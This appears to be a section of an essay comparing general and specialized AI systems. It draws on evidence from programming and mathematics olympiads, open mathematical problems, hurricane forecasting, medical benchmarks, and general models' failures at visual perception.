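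*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) made a closer comparison, on a single set of problems. OpenAI started with o1, a general model trained to reason at length before answering. It trained o1 further on coding to compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, and called the result o1-ioi. It also designed a strategy in which the system wrote thousands of candidate programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs on test cases, ranked the groups and submitted the most promising programs. The successor to o1, o3, had more training by trial and error but no strategy designed for the contest.

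| System | Contest | Score | Gold medal | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | IMO 2024 | 28 of 42 | 29 | Problems translated by people, up to three days each |
| Gemini Deep Think, tuned | IMO 2025 | 35 of 42 | 35 | Ordinary language, normal time limit |
| o1-ioi | IOI 2024 | 213 of 600 | About 360 | Live, 50 submissions per problem |
| o1-ioi | IOI 2024 | 362 of 600 | About 360 | 10,000 submissions per problem |
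| o3 | IOI 2024 | 396 of 600 | About 360 | Tested afterwards, 50 submissions per problem |

Specialization helped o1. If o1-ioi had picked its 50 submissions at random, it would have averaged 156 points instead of 213. On Codeforces, a website that rates competitive programmers, o1 had a rating of 1673. The extra training raised this to 1807, and adding the full strategy raised it to 2214. But o3 reached 2724 without the strategy. It had learned to do something similar on its own, often writing a slow, simple program to check the answers of a faster one.

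OpenAI did not hold the amount of training constant, so the comparison can't show that a general system beats a specialized one with the same resources. It does show how quickly a specialized system can lose its lead. Tuning added 541 points to o1's rating, but the next general model scored 510 points higher than the tuned version.

Contest strategies designed by people still help weaker models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used a similar process of generating, grouping and ranking programs to bring gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, to a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems. Training can also carry over from one contest to another. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, say that Gemini's result in that contest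 built directly on the work for the mathematics olympiad.

### General models and open theorems

In May 2026 a general model settled a problem that mathematicians had worked on for 80 years. Paul Erdős had asked, for a given number of points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement could have many more such pairs than his carefully spaced grids. An internal OpenAI model found arrangements with far more. OpenAI says it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics, given it a system for searching proof strategies, or aimed it at this problem in particular. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* likewise describes it as a language model trained for general reasoning.

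In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, working with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that the proof covers the generalized form of the hypothesis and runs to 17.4 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs.

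These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's advice to build "the strongest available specialists" for high-stakes fields such as scientific discovery. A specialist makes most sense when engineers know in advance what it will have to do. An open problem may need ideas from an unexpected branch of mathematics, so a model with broad knowledge has an advantage.

### Hurricanes

Specialized AI systems have an advantage in weather forecasting. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) describes a model whose three-day cyclone forecasts are as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Dan Brown, operations chief at the US National Hurricane Center, named it among the best-performing aids for predicting a storm's path and strength. He also named the center's own HCCA, which combines the forecasts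 of several models. Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) reports that by September, DeepMind's model was predicting storm tracks more accurately than the center's official forecasts.

Like AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's cyclone model is specialized in one field but broad within it. Ferran Alet, who leads DeepMind's cyclone work, told AFP that Google uses the same model for everyday weather. Forecasters used to need coarse global models for a storm's path and detailed local ones for its strength. DeepMind replaced both with a single model, trained on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. That is a small number of storms for a neural network to learn from, so the wider data probably helped.

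### Medicine

The evidence from medicine is mixed. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), general models consistently beat specialized medical ones, and the general GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%. But Med-Gemma, a small medical model, scored 5.9%, close to Gemini 2.5 Flash's 6.4%, so specialization may suit hospitals that need a model small enough to run on their own computers. *Medmarks* (2026) found that extra medical training usually improved general models. A newer general model could still narrowly beat a medically trained one on some tests, much as o3 overtook o1-ioi.

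*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) used doctors' real questions and reported a different result from benchmarks. The top-ranked system was OpenEvidence, a tool built for clinicians. Such a product can be specialized in the sources it searches and how it presents answers, even if a general language model writes them.

### Where general models still fail

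*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 general models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects.

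Kelly and colleagues measured how often a model could answer four versions of a question correctly four times each. Longer reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score by 42 percentage points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but by only 3 on vision. On the draft questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and reasoning, while the models did best on mathematics and worst on vision.

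This supports LeCun's view that skill with language does not bring an equal understanding of what things look like. It is weaker evidence for building specialized systems, because Kelly and colleagues tested no specialized vision systems, allowed no tools, and chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. General models are also improving at vision without losing their other abilities. On the same strict measure, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31% on vision and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 62%. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90%.

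These cases suggest that general models do best when people can state a problem in words or code, when ideas from other fields might help, and when nobody knows what the next problem will be. Specialized models do best when the same kind of question keeps coming up, when the data look nothing like text, as with air pressure or protein structures, or when the system has to be small, fast or cheap to run. A weather service, for example, needs a new forecast every few hours, and DeepMind's model can produce a 15-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip.

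### Tuned models and specialist tools

Many of the strongest systems are partly general and partly specialized. Goldfeder and colleagues allow for this, saying that a system that folds both proteins and laundry won't match a protein-folding specialist "unless it internally recovers specialization", for example through routing or dedicated submodels. The exception is reasonable, but it makes the claim very hard to refute. If a general model beat every specialist, they could say it must contain specialized parts.

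Tuned general models support half of their case, because they show that concentrating on a task helps. DeepMind and OpenAI both tuned their models for olympiads, and the o1 results show that this worked. But both companies started from a model trained on a huge range of material instead of building a new one for the contest. If the broad training had mostly interfered with mathematics, such a model would have been a poor starting point. LeCun seems to accept this approach for science. He told Manyika that researchers might train a generic model on data from many sources and then fine-tune it for a particular experiment.

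When a general system succeeds with specialized tools, some of the credit belongs to the tools. In *Numina-Lean-Agent*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) connected Claude Code, a general programming assistant, to Lean and a search engine for theorems. Without any extra training, it solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a notoriously hard exam for undergraduates. This matched AxiomProver, a system built for formal proofs, though AxiomProver was faster, taking about 45 hours in total compared with nearly 65 for Claude Code. Aristotle, another specialized system, solved ten according to *Numina-Lean-Agent* and nine according to *LEAP* (2026). *LEAP*, which organizes language models into a system for finding proofs, then solved all 12 in under 14 hours.

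Lean is highly specialized software, and the general model could not have produced checked proofs without it. That fits the authors' advice to combine specialists into larger systems. But they want engineers to design how the parts work together, whereas Claude Code chose which tool to use and when. The tool that made the biggest difference was also general. It consisted of two copies of Gemini, one writing proofs in ordinary language and the other looking for mistakes. Without it, the system solved only 4 of the 12 problems. With it, the system solved 11, and it solved the last one after Liu and colleagues had it work on the key step separately.
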